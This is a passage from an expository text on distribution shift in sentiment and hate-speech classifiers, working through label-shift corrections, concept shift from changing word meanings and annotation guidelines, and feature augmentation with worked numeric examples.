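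Even when a review's author gave the rating, we can't be certain whether the rating or the text came first. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish a reviewer who picks a rating and then justifies it from one who describes the experience, weighs the pros and cons and then settles on a rating. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to tell the two apart using a finding from psychology that snap judgements of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of every sentence and inferred that the text came first if the star rating was closer to the average over all sentences than to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. Otherwise, they inferred that the rating came first.

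By this test, the rating came first in 44% of 34,851 Yelp reviews, 46% of 2,582 Amazon reviews and 61% of 9,696 app reviews. The test assigns every review an order, even when the two fits barely differ, and nobody asked the reviewers which came first. A test that mostly picked up noise would also produce a nearly even split. The reviewer's experience with the product probably shaped both the rating and the text, whichever came first.

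Sometimes the sampling procedure is enough to identify label shift, without any causal theory. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from medical studies that recruit equal numbers of patients with and without a disease. Selecting by label changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y). The balanced Amazon benchmark was also sampled by label. If the selection within each class was random, there is only label shift when a classifier trained on the benchmark's book reviews is applied to the full, mostly positive collection of book reviews. When it is applied to kitchen reviews, the wording also differs.

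### How a change in proportions biases the results

Suppose a classifier trained on balanced reviews recognizes 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones. Under label shift, both rates stay the same in the target data because they depend only on how the reviews in each class are worded. The table gives the expected counts per 1,000 reviews.

| | Source, 50% positive | Target, 90% positive |
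|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews labelled positive | 450 | 810 |
| Positive reviews labelled negative | 50 | 90 |
| Negative reviews labelled negative | 400 | 80 |
| Negative reviews labelled positive | 100 | 20 |
| Share labelled positive | 55% | 83% |
| "Negative" verdicts that are wrong | 11% | 53% |
| "Positive" verdicts that are wrong | 18% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |

Accuracy goes up, but more than half of the "negative" predictions are now wrong. If a shop used these predictions to decide which customers to apologize to, most of its apologies would go to satisfied customers.

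The estimated share of positive reviews is biased too. González and colleagues call the practice of labelling every item and reporting the totals "classify and count". If the true positive share is θ, this classifier's estimate is 0.20 + 0.70θ on average. The estimate is too high when fewer than two thirds of reviews are positive and too low when more are. A rise from 50% to 90% would be reported as 55% to 83%, which is 70% of the real increase.

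Language models that grade other models' answers have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With those error rates, a model that got everything wrong would score 30% and a perfect model 90%.

### Correcting the share and the single predictions

Let p be the share labelled positive, q₁ the classifier's recognition rate for positive reviews and q₀ its rate for negative ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, by solving one equation for θ:

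p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, θ = (0.83 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.90. The developer needs the two recognition rates, measured on held-out source reviews, and the classifier's predictions on the target data, but no target labels.

The new share can then correct individual predictions. Saerens and colleagues obtain the formula by writing Bayes' rule for source and target and setting the two versions of P(x|y) equal:

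P_T(y|x) ∝ P_S(y|x) · P_T(y) / P_S(y)

With two classes, this multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant. The odds of a positive review are 1 in the balanced source and 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the target, so the constant is 9. A review that scored 0.40 in the source has odds of 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 6, a probability of 6/7 ≈ 0.86. Every review with an original score between 0.10 and 0.50 switches from negative to positive. For logistic regression, the correction adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to the constant b and leaves the word weights unchanged.

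Averaging the corrected probabilities gives the corrected share of positive reviews, but counting the corrected labels does not. Suppose the developer has only the classifier's verdicts, without scores. In the target, a review is positive with probability 0.976 if its verdict is "positive" and 0.529 if its verdict is "negative", so the most accurate rule labels every review positive. Its accuracy is 90%, slightly better than before the correction, but counting its labels gives a positive share of 100%. Since 83% of the verdicts are "positive" and 17% are "negative", the average of the corrected probabilities is 0.83 × 0.976 + 0.17 × 0.529, or 90%.

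### Black-box shift estimation

With more than two classes, the correction becomes a system of linear equations, one per class, which Saerens and colleagues already described as the standard procedure. Lipton and colleagues proved that the resulting estimate converges to the true shares as the samples grow. They call the method black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the labels that the classifier returns and makes no use of how it works inside. The steps are:

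1. Split the labelled source data, and train the classifier on one half.
2. On the other half, compute the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of examples with predicted class i and true class j.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target data and record the share μ_i of predictions for each class i.
4. Solve μ = Cw for w, whose entries are the ratios P_T(y)/P_S(y).

In the example, the equations are 0.45w₁ + 0.10w₂ = 0.83 and 0.05w₁ + 0.40w₂ = 0.17. Solving them gives w₁ = 1.8 and w₂ = 0.2, and multiplying each ratio by its class's source share of 50% gives target shares of 90% and 10%. The ratios are also the importance weights under label shift, with one weight per class instead of one per input. Lipton and colleagues set any negative weights to zero, then retrain the classifier with the weights.

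The method requires that P(X|Y) be the same in both domains, that every class in the target also occur in the source, and that C be invertible. The classifier itself can be biased or inaccurate. The calculation involves only a matrix with one row and column per class, so the number of input features doesn't directly affect its precision. For text, this is a large advantage over estimating P_T(x)/P_S(x). In tests on images of handwritten digits, the error of a competing method based on kernel mean matching fell more slowly as data increased, and that method could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. With extremely small datasets, though, black-box shift estimation did worse than no correction, because splitting the data left too little for training.

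### Expectation-maximization and calibration

Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its verdicts. It is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data, here the target labels, are missing:

1. Start with the source shares as the estimate of the target shares.
2. Rescale the probabilities of every target review with the formula above, using the current estimate.
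3. Average the rescaled probabilities to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the classifier in the example assigns a 0.82 probability of being positive to every review it labels "positive" and 0.11 to every review it labels "negative", and that these probabilities are correct for the source. The estimated share of positive reviews in the target starts at 50%, moves to 70%, 80%, 84% and 86%, and eventually reaches 90%. Each round makes the observed target reviews more probable under the estimated shares.

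This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 80% of the source reviews given a probability of 0.8 are positive. Suppose the same classifier is overconfident and reports 0.95 and 0.05. EM then estimates 87% positive reviews for the target and 56% for the source, where nothing has shifted. Black-box shift estimation still gives 90% and 50% because the predicted labels haven't changed.

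Calibrating first removes much of this weakness. Bias-corrected temperature scaling uses labelled source data to fit one factor that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme, plus a separate adjustment for each class. Zhang (2026) reports in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that EM with this calibration clearly beat the confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons. Zhang's own method, LEIP, was more accurate than EM on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), under different calibrations and amounts of shift.

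Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix correction on the artificial dataset Ringnorm and three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on balanced data and tested them on unbalanced data. All figures are percentages.

| Test data | True share | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
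| Ringnorm | 10 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Ringnorm | 90 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 20 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

EM's estimates were closer in every row but the last, though most were still too close to the 50% of the training data. The comparison probably overstates EM's advantage, because Saerens and colleagues computed the confusion matrix on the training cases. A network usually recognizes those better than new ones, so the correction based on it would have been too small. The two corrections also gave nearly the same accuracy, except on the diabetes data, where EM was 1.9 points better.

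When the test data were balanced like the training data, EM reduced accuracy on Ringnorm from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend correcting only if the change in class proportions is significant under a likelihood-ratio test.

### Pretrained models with unknown source proportions

Both methods need the class shares of the source. A pretrained model that classifies reviews without task-specific training has no such shares, or none that its users can look up. Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, work with CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. They assume that its source shares are equal for all classes and run a version of EM as unlabelled images arrive. They report consistent gains over earlier methods across 14 datasets. They suggest that label shift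 may matter more than covariate shift for such models, because the training data are varied enough to cover most target inputs, but they offer this as a reason for studying label shift and not as a measured result.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, estimate the missing shares instead. They average the model's predicted probabilities over unlabelled examples from before the shift and call this the implicit prior. If the model were calibrated, the average would equal the true class shares. For the pretrained models they tested, the average was close to the true shares on one set of digital assistant requests but far off on financial sentiment, where the models were biased toward some labels. This bias also casts doubt on the assumption of equal shares.

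Their main experiment compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option the user lists, with DeBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned on labelled examples of each task. They resampled each of five test sets to 50 different class distributions, which changes P(Y) but keeps P(X|Y) fixed. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This error grew significantly more for Jev than for DeBERTa on only one test set, financial sentiment, where the difference was 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over 2,000 simulated shifts, the difference was at most one percentage point on every test set.

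EM with the implicit prior reduced Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech. These two datasets had the largest errors even without a shift, at 9.5 and 27.9 points. EM made no significant difference on the other three datasets. Recalibrating with labelled examples from before the shift reduced the error much further, so most of Jev's miscalibration on these tasks did not come from the change in proportions.

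### When the correction misleads

The denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1, known as Youden's J, measures how well the classifier separates the classes. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one whose predictions are unrelated to the true labels. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. With 500 held-out source reviews of each class and 1,000 target reviews, the corrected share in the example has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the classifier recognized only 55% of each class, J would be 0.10 and the standard error about 26 points. With several classes, the same problem arises when the confusion matrix is close to singular, for example because the classifier rarely distinguishes four-star reviews from five-star ones. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes or using the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted labels. Their algorithm makes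 no correction if the matrix is too close to singular.

Small target samples also make the estimate unreliable. With 100 target reviews instead of 1,000, the standard error in the example rises from 2.4 to 5.6 points, and the formula can return impossible values. If the classifier labels 15 of the 100 reviews positive, the corrected share is (0.15 − 0.20) / 0.70 = −7%. Han and colleagues rely mostly on a preset class distribution for the first few images in a stream, and give the data more weight as images accumulate.

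If P(X|Y) changes, a larger sample doesn't help. Suppose customers in the target praise products in less familiar words, so the classifier recognizes 80% of positive reviews instead of 90%. When 90% of the reviews are positive, it labels 74% of them all as positive, and the correction raises this only to 77%. When half are positive, the uncorrected count happens to be right at 50%, and the correction lowers it to 43%. González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and found that many methods that work well under label shift don't work well under the other kinds. None of the methods they tested worked well under every kind.

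The error can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when a judge's error rates are measured on one model's answers and reused for another's. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. On the same questions, a correction with shared error rates gave the less accurate model a confident lead. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on a shared correction, which requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

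Unlabeled target data can partly test the label shift assumption. Under label shift, the frequency of each word in the target must be a mixture of its frequencies in positive and negative source reviews, with the same proportions for every word. If "hilarious" occurs in 1% of both positive and negative kitchen reviews but in 10% of DVD reviews, no mixture of the two can produce the 10%. Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this test, which weights the source examples by the estimated ratios and compares the result with the target inputs. A gap larger than sampling error means that something besides the class proportions changed. The test needs more features than shares to estimate. With "disappointed" as the only feature, a positive share of 90% fits the target perfectly even if the true share is 56%.

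## Concept shift: the same input deserves a different label

Under concept shift, P(Y|X) differs between source and target, so a classifier can learn the source's rule perfectly and still mislabel target inputs. One cause is a change in what the inputs mean, as when a word expresses praise in one setting and a complaint in another. Another is a change in how people assign labels, even if they understand the inputs in the same way.

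The terminology for concept shift varies. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) lists "concept drift" and "conditional shift" as synonyms. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, instead use "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y). They call concept shift the most severe form of distribution shift.

Words that change their meaning between domains produce context feature bias. *Bias and Fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *A Course in Machine Learning*, gives the example of "very small", which is praise in a review of a USB drive and a complaint in a review of a hotel room. Frequency feature bias occurs when the classifier has too little data to learn a word's weight. With context feature bias, a classifier trained on USB drive reviews may have plenty of data and learn the correct weight for those reviews, but that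 weight is wrong for hotel rooms.

### A weight with the wrong sign

Suppose a classifier trained on phone reviews has b = 0 and weights of +1.5 for "small" and −1.0 for "noisy". A hotel review reading "small, noisy" scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, or a 62% probability of being positive. A classifier trained on hotel reviews might have the same b and the same weight for "noisy", but −1.5 for "small". It would give the same review a score of −2.5, or a probability of 8%.

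The phone classifier is more confident about a hotel review that mentions only the small room, giving it an 82% chance of being positive, while the hotel classifier gives it 18%. Unlike an unfamiliar word, which adds nothing to the score, "small" adds its full weight in the wrong direction, and the score doesn't show that anything is wrong.

For every hotel review that contains "small", the phone classifier's log-odds are 3.0 too high, so the odds of a positive label are about 20 times too high. Hotels with small rooms would look better than they should, however many reviews they had. The correction for label shift can't fix this, because it changes only the constant b. Lowering b by 3.0 would correct the scores of reviews that contain "small" but make every other score 3.0 too low.

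More phone reviews make the problem worse. If few early reviews mention size, the penalty on large weights might keep the weight for "small" at +0.5 at first and let it grow as reviews accumulate. "Noisy" is more common in this example, and its weight stays at −1.0.

| Training data | Weight for "small" | "small, noisy": chance of positive | "small": chance of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few phone reviews | +0.5 | 38% | 62% |
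| More phone reviews | +1.0 | 50% | 73% |
| Many phone reviews | +1.5 | 62% | 82% |
| Hotel reviews | −1.5 | 8% | 18% |

When trained on a few phone reviews, the classifier correctly labels "small, noisy" as negative. After training on many, it labels the same review positive, even though its accuracy on held-out phone reviews has probably improved. Importance weighting can have the same effect. If "small" is more common in hotel reviews, weighting gives more weight to the phone reviews that contain it, and most of those are positive.

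### Two targets with the same reviews

Unlabelled hotel reviews can't reveal the error by themselves. A thought experiment with two possible targets, a "praise world" and a "complaint world", shows why. It has three premises:

1. The developer has labelled phone reviews and unlabelled target reviews, and knows nothing else about the target.
2. The unlabelled reviews are identical in the two worlds.
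3. Every review that contains "small" is positive in the praise world and negative in the complaint world. All other reviews have the same label in both.

By premises 1 and 2, the developer has the same data in either world. Any test on the inputs therefore gives the same result in both, and any training method produces the same classifier. By premise 3, whatever label that classifier gives a review containing "small" is right in one world and wrong in the other. If 20% of the reviews contain the word, the classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to at least 20%, so at least one is 10% or more. In the worse of the two worlds, the classifier does no better on these reviews than a coin flip would.

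Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) state in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target's inputs, P(Y|X) in the target could be anything. Without assumptions about the classifier, its target accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X). Changing the training method doesn't remove this ambiguity. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, describe two tasks with indistinguishable data in which reweighting greatly improves the result for one and badly harms it for the other.

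To escape the conclusion, a developer has to deny one of the premises.

Covariate shift assumes that the labeling rule stays the same, and label shift assumes that the wording of each class does. Garg and colleagues note that covariate shift (with overlap) and label shift each leave only one possible P(Y|X) for the target. Under covariate shift, "small" is praise in hotel reviews because it is praise in phone reviews. Under label shift, "small" must remain more common in positive reviews than in negative ones. Both assumptions rule out the correct reading, that "small" is a complaint about hotel rooms.

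**We can assume that the surrounding words settle a word's meaning.** Suppose "noisy" is a complaint in every domain, and "small" occurs in 40% of the target reviews that contain "noisy" but in only 10% of those that don't. If words that occur together usually express the same opinion, "small" is a complaint in the target domain. Under this assumption, premises 2 and 3 cannot both hold, since "small" would occur with different words if it were praise. The assumption is plausible but can fail. Hotels near a station may have rooms that are both small and noisy, and guests might still like the small rooms for being cosy.

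Whether the problem counts as concept shift also depends on how much of the text X includes. Someone who reads "small hotel room" and "small phone" in full can judge both by one rule, so P(Y|X) is the same if X is the whole text and differs only if X is the single word. *Bias and Fairness* gives an extreme example. If the 29th decimal digit of some feature is odd in the source and even in the target, one fixed rule can use that digit to reverse every label between the two. Including more context therefore turns concept shift into covariate shift without overlap. The added context doesn't help a classifier trained only on phone reviews, because it has never seen "small hotel room" and has no evidence about how to weight the phrase.

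**Getting more information about the target** denies premise 1. In the thought experiment, a single labelled review that contains "small" would be enough to identify the right world. Real words are less consistent, but a few labels are usually enough. If 82% of the reviews containing "small" are positive in one world and 18% in the other, the majority label among five of them identifies the right world 96% of the time. If a tenth of hotel reviews contain the word, 50 reviews chosen at random include about five that do. A developer who already suspects that "small" is the problem can label only reviews that contain it.

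### Where annotators draw the line

The correct label can also change when no word changes its meaning. In medical examples from Abdelsamea and colleagues, the same scan deserves a different label after doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis or when a hospital defines an outcome differently.

Concept shift can occur in review data when developers turn star ratings into two classes. Suppose 10% of the reviews in a collection have one star, 10% have two, 15% have three, 25% have four and 40% have five.

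| Rule for "positive" | Share of positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Four or five stars | 65% |
| Three to five stars | 80% |
| Four or five stars, with three-star reviews left out | 76% |

A classifier that follows the four-star rule perfectly has a 15% error rate under the three-star rule. All its errors are three-star reviews that it labels negative. Black-box shift estimation would not detect the change. It would estimate a positive share of 65% under both rules, because the reviews and the classifier's predictions are the same.

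A moved cut-off is one of the easier kinds of concept shift to correct. If the classifier's scores rank the reviews correctly from worst to best, the developer only has to change the constant b, or equivalently the threshold for calling a review positive. To choose the new threshold, the developer needs some labels from the target, or at least the share of positive reviews under the new rule. Changing the threshold doesn't help if the two sets of annotators disagree about how the reviews should be ranked.

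### Classes missing from one side

The source or target data may also have a class that the other lacks. Zhang and Gao (2019), in *Transfer Adaptation Learning*, group these problems by which classes the source and target share. In closed-set adaptation, the source and target have the same classes. In partial adaptation, the target has only some of the source's classes. In open-set adaptation, the target has all of the source's classes and at least one more.

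In partial adaptation, the target lacks some of the source's classes, so the classifier may predict a class that doesn't occur there. For example, the source may have positive, negative and neutral reviews, and the target only positive and negative ones. The classifier might give a target review a 45% chance of being neutral, 35% of being positive and 20% of being negative. A developer who knows that the target has no neutral reviews can drop that class and rescale the other two probabilities, which gives a 64% chance of positive. If the wording typical of each remaining class is unchanged, partial adaptation is a case of label shift in which one class has a share of zero, so developers can also use the methods for estimating class shares to detect that the class is missing.

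Open-set adaptation is harder because the source has no examples of the extra class, which also rules out black-box shift estimation. If 30% of target reviews are neutral and the classifier can only output "positive" or "negative", its accuracy can't exceed 70%. It labels the neutral reviews by the words they contain rather than splitting them evenly, so a phone review that mentions small size as a plain fact gets an 82% chance of being positive.

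The classifier can abstain when its confidence is low, but the neutral phone review would pass most confidence thresholds. Zhang and Gao report that reweighting examples by predicted probability, or by entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes), has become common in closed-set, partial and open-set adaptation. These weights depend on the classifier being less certain about examples from a class that the other domain lacks.

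### Hate speech under several definitions

The same label can have different meanings in different datasets. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares six public English datasets of abusive messages, four of which have a class for hate speech.

| Dataset | What counts as hate speech |
|---|---|
| Waseem (Twitter) | Sexist or racist slurs, attacks on a minority, unfounded criticism of one, support for certain hashtags and several other criteria |
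| Davidson (Twitter) | Language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members, but not all offensive language |
| HatEval (Twitter) | Disparaging a person or group for a characteristic such as race, gender or religion, with messages about immigrants and women |
| Toxkaggle (Wikipedia comments) | "Identity hate", for which Fortuna and colleagues found no definition |

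A tweet that supports a hashtag on Waseem's list is hate speech under Waseem's guideline, but it may not be under Davidson's if it doesn't express hatred or insult anyone. The datasets also contain very different mixes of messages, with 68% of Waseem's free of hate speech and only 17% of Davidson's neither hateful nor offensive.

Fortuna and colleagues represented each class in several public datasets by the average of its messages' word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The hate speech class in the Davidson dataset was close to HatEval's and to Toxkaggle's "identity hate" but further from Waseem's. They also ran Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, on the messages. It recognized hate speech less well in HatEval than in Davidson, and even less well in Toxkaggle, although Toxkaggle came from Perspective's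 own developers. They conclude that differing definitions make most of the public datasets incompatible.

This evidence mixes concept shift with covariate shift. Average word vectors depend on what people were writing about as well as on what annotators counted as hateful, and the datasets differ in both. *xList-Hate* (2026) likewise attributes poor results across datasets partly to varying definitions and partly to shortcuts, such as words that happen to co-occur with a label in one dataset.

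*K-HATERS* (2023) introduces a Korean hate speech dataset and compares classifiers trained on different Korean datasets, using 8,367 training posts from each and a single test set. One classifier tended to label posts as hate when the K-HATERS annotators had rated them only "offensive", while another, trained on the dataset K-MHaS, often labelled such posts normal. A moderation team that switched between these two training sets would therefore see its classifier's errors change between too severe and too lenient. A classifier trained on a third dataset, KoLD, transferred well, coming within 4 percentage points of one trained on K-HATERS itself.

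### Emotion labels on identical texts

In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) used classifiers trained on different datasets to score the same texts. The datasets were GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media posts), which all have labels for anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They trained a single language model on all three, with a separate output layer, or head, for each dataset.

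Of 2,765 texts from BRIGHTER, the BRIGHTER head marked 70.8% as fearful and the GoEmotions head marked 7.6%. The two heads ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. They therefore differ mostly in how much fear a text must show to be labeled fearful. GoEmotions' separate label for nervousness, which might cover some of the milder cases, explains little of the difference. Combining that label with fear reduced the average gap between the two heads' probabilities only from 0.517 to 0.507.

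The XED and BRIGHTER heads ranked texts differently for surprise, with a rank correlation of 0.33. The XED head placed the text "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" near the 77th percentile for surprise, while the BRIGHTER head placed it near the 5th. Where the rankings differed, BRIGHTER's human labels often matched the BRIGHTER head's ranking. Of 103 texts that the BRIGHTER head ranked in its top quarter and the XED head in its bottom quarter, 66 had the label "surprise". Of 28 texts with the reverse pattern, only 1 had that label.

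The heads were trained on different texts as well as different guidelines, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. But the choice of training data can change a study's conclusion. Öhman and Koufakou compared tweets from 2016 and 2017, using each tweet's rank instead of its raw score. Surprise was higher in 2016 with the BRIGHTER head but higher in 2017 with the XED head, and both differences were larger than sampling error. The share of tweets that humans labeled as surprised was almost the same in both years, so the human labels don't show which head was right.

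They also trained separate classifiers on each dataset and applied them to the other two. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that have the label with the share of texts with the label that the classifier flags. With its original thresholds, the XED classifier had an average F1 of 0.02 on BRIGHTER. New thresholds, chosen with labelled BRIGHTER texts, raised it to 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a classifier trained on BRIGHTER. When the XED classifier was applied to GoEmotions, however, F1 stayed at 0.17 even with new thresholds, compared with 0.57 for GoEmotions' own classifier.

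The next table shows how much several corrections reduced the error in the predicted probabilities. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0), minus that average for a classifier trained on the target dataset.

| Correction | What it needs from the target | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.112 |
| EM for label shift | Unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
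| Constant computed from the label shares | The share of texts with each label | 0.055 |
| Fitted constant | Labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Fitted constant and slope | Labelled texts | 0.029 |
| Any order-preserving change | Labelled texts | 0.023 |

EM, the only correction that relied on unlabelled target texts, increased the error. It assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same, but here both the texts and the annotators' criteria changed. Correcting with the known label shares of the two datasets removed half the error, so much of the mismatch came from different label shares, which EM failed to recover from the texts.

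None of these corrections changes how a classifier ranks the texts, except by creating ties, so they can't restore its ability to tell texts with a label from texts without it. By one measure, the transferred classifiers had 55% less of this ability than classifiers trained on the target data, and 82% less for surprise.

### Training with a few target labels

A small labelled sample from the target is the most general remedy, because it provides direct evidence about P(Y|X). If the model ranks inputs correctly, the developer can use the sample to choose a new threshold. Öhman and Koufakou found that when XED was the target, recalibrating on about 50 randomly chosen texts worked nearly as well as using the full set of 2,810. GoEmotions needed more, because some of its labels are so rare that a small sample often contains no examples of them. For BRIGHTER, extra labels hardly reduced the remaining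 error.

A new threshold doesn't change the weight of "small". To change it, the developer has to train on the target labels, and the obvious method is to pool them with the source data. Suppose 1,000 phone reviews contain "small", 82% of them positive, and 50 labelled hotel reviews contain it, 18% of them positive. In the pooled data, 79% of the reviews with "small" are positive, so the hotel reviews have little effect. Giving each phone review a weight of 0.05 balances the two sets, but then the weighted share of positive reviews is 50% and "small" loses its influence in both domains, because a classifier with one weight per word can't represent both meanings.

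Training on the 50 hotel reviews alone would give "small" the right sign but discard what the phone reviews show about words that are praise in both domains, such as "awesome". Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derive the best balance between source and target error from the sizes of the two samples, the distance between the domains and the complexity of the model, but the same balance applies to all features, including both "small" and "awesome".

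Another method, which Chelba and Acero introduced in 2004, keeps the source weights as a starting point. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights, ‖w‖², with ‖w − w_S‖², where w_S are the weights learned from the source. "Awesome" then keeps its phone weight unless the hotel reviews contradict it, while "small" can move away from +1.5 if those reviews provide enough evidence.

### Shared and separate copies of each feature

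Feature augmentation, the method in Daumé's *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2009), learns both sets of weights at the same time. It makes three copies of every feature: one for both domains, one for the source only and one for the target only. A source input x becomes (x, x, 0) and a target input becomes (x, 0, x), where 0 is a list of zeros. Daumé's program for this conversion was ten lines long. The developer then pools the converted source and target data and trains an ordinary classifier on them.

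If a word's shared, source and target copies have weights g, s and t, its total weight is g + s in phone reviews and g + t in hotel reviews. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) gives the training objective, which adds the errors on both domains to a penalty on the squared weights. Because g affects both domains, the method has to fit both at the same time.

If the data require the total weights in the table's second and third columns, minimizing g² + s² + t² determines the three copies.

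| Word | Total weight, phones | Total weight, hotels | Shared (g) | Phones only (s) | Hotels only (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| "noisy" | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| "awesome", absent from the hotel sample | +1.5 | no evidence | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |

"Small" gets opposite weights for phones and hotels, so the model correctly rates the hotel review "small, noisy" as negative, with a score of −2.5 and an 8% chance of being positive. The weight for "noisy" comes mostly from the shared copy. "Awesome" doesn't occur in any labelled hotel review, but the shared copy still gives it a hotel weight of +0.75, half its weight for phones.

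For a word with total weights u in the source and v in the target, the smallest possible penalty is

[u² + v² + (u − v)²] / 3

The last term penalizes differences between the domains, so the two weights differ only if the data justify it. Daumé derives an approximate version and notes the similarity to Chelba and Acero's method. He suggests that feature augmentation does better because it learns both domains' weights jointly instead of one after the other. The method also extends to more than two domains. With 5,000 terms and four kinds of product, a classifier would have five copies of each term, or 25,000 features.

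Daumé tested it on tasks that assign a label to each word in a text, such as its part of speech. These tasks have context feature bias too. For example, "monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware. The table gives some of his error rates in percent. "Source as starting point" is Chelba and Acero's method.

| Target (task) | Source only | Target only | Pooled | Source as starting point | Feature augmentation |
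|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts (parts of speech) | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.99 | 3.61 |
| Switchboard conversations (phrases) | 15.90 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 3.60 | 3.51 |
| Broadcast news (names) | 4.98 | 2.37 | 2.29 | 2.06 | 1.98 |
| Brown corpus, all sections (phrases) | 6.35 | 5.75 | 4.80 | 4.72 | 4.65 |
| Brown corpus, section "cm" (phrases) | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.08 | 4.89 |

The biomedical and Switchboard results show negative transfer. Pooling gave a higher error than training on the target alone, because the much larger source outweighed the target data. Feature augmentation used the same source data and gave a lower error than training on the target alone.

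The method did poorly on the individual sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts. On section "cm" it did even worse than training on the source alone. In all eight sections, training on the source alone worked better than training on the target alone, which suggested to Daumé that the domains were too similar for separate copies to help. When domains are that similar, splitting the weights only makes them harder to learn. *Bias and Fairness* recommends the method for domains that are neither too close nor too far apart, and advises always comparing it with training on the source, on the target and on both pooled.

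The method needs labelled target examples of the words that have changed meaning, though nobody has to know in advance which words those are. If "small" is missing from the hotel sample, its hotel weight will be +0.75, which still has the wrong sign.

### Relabelling and mapping labels

If the annotators' guideline changed rather than the meaning of the words, a developer who has the source texts can have people relabel them under the target's guideline. Relabeling doesn't help with "small", because the phone reviews are already labeled correctly for phones.

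A shared guideline doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) relabelled three datasets, using the United Nations definition of hate speech for one of them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.71 for sentiment and 0.68 for stance (whether a writer is for or against something), but only 0.52 for hate speech. The three annotators settled their differences by looking up more information about the writer and discussing each case until they agreed.

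Mapping both label sets onto a common one takes less work than relabeling because nobody has to read the texts again. It only works from finer labels to coarser ones, such as from five star grades to "positive" and "negative". *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) reduces sixteen datasets in four languages to "hate" and "neutral". Three of them originally separated hateful from merely offensive messages, but the mapping counts both as hate. The paper warns that this simplification may make classifiers appear to find more of the hate speech than they do.

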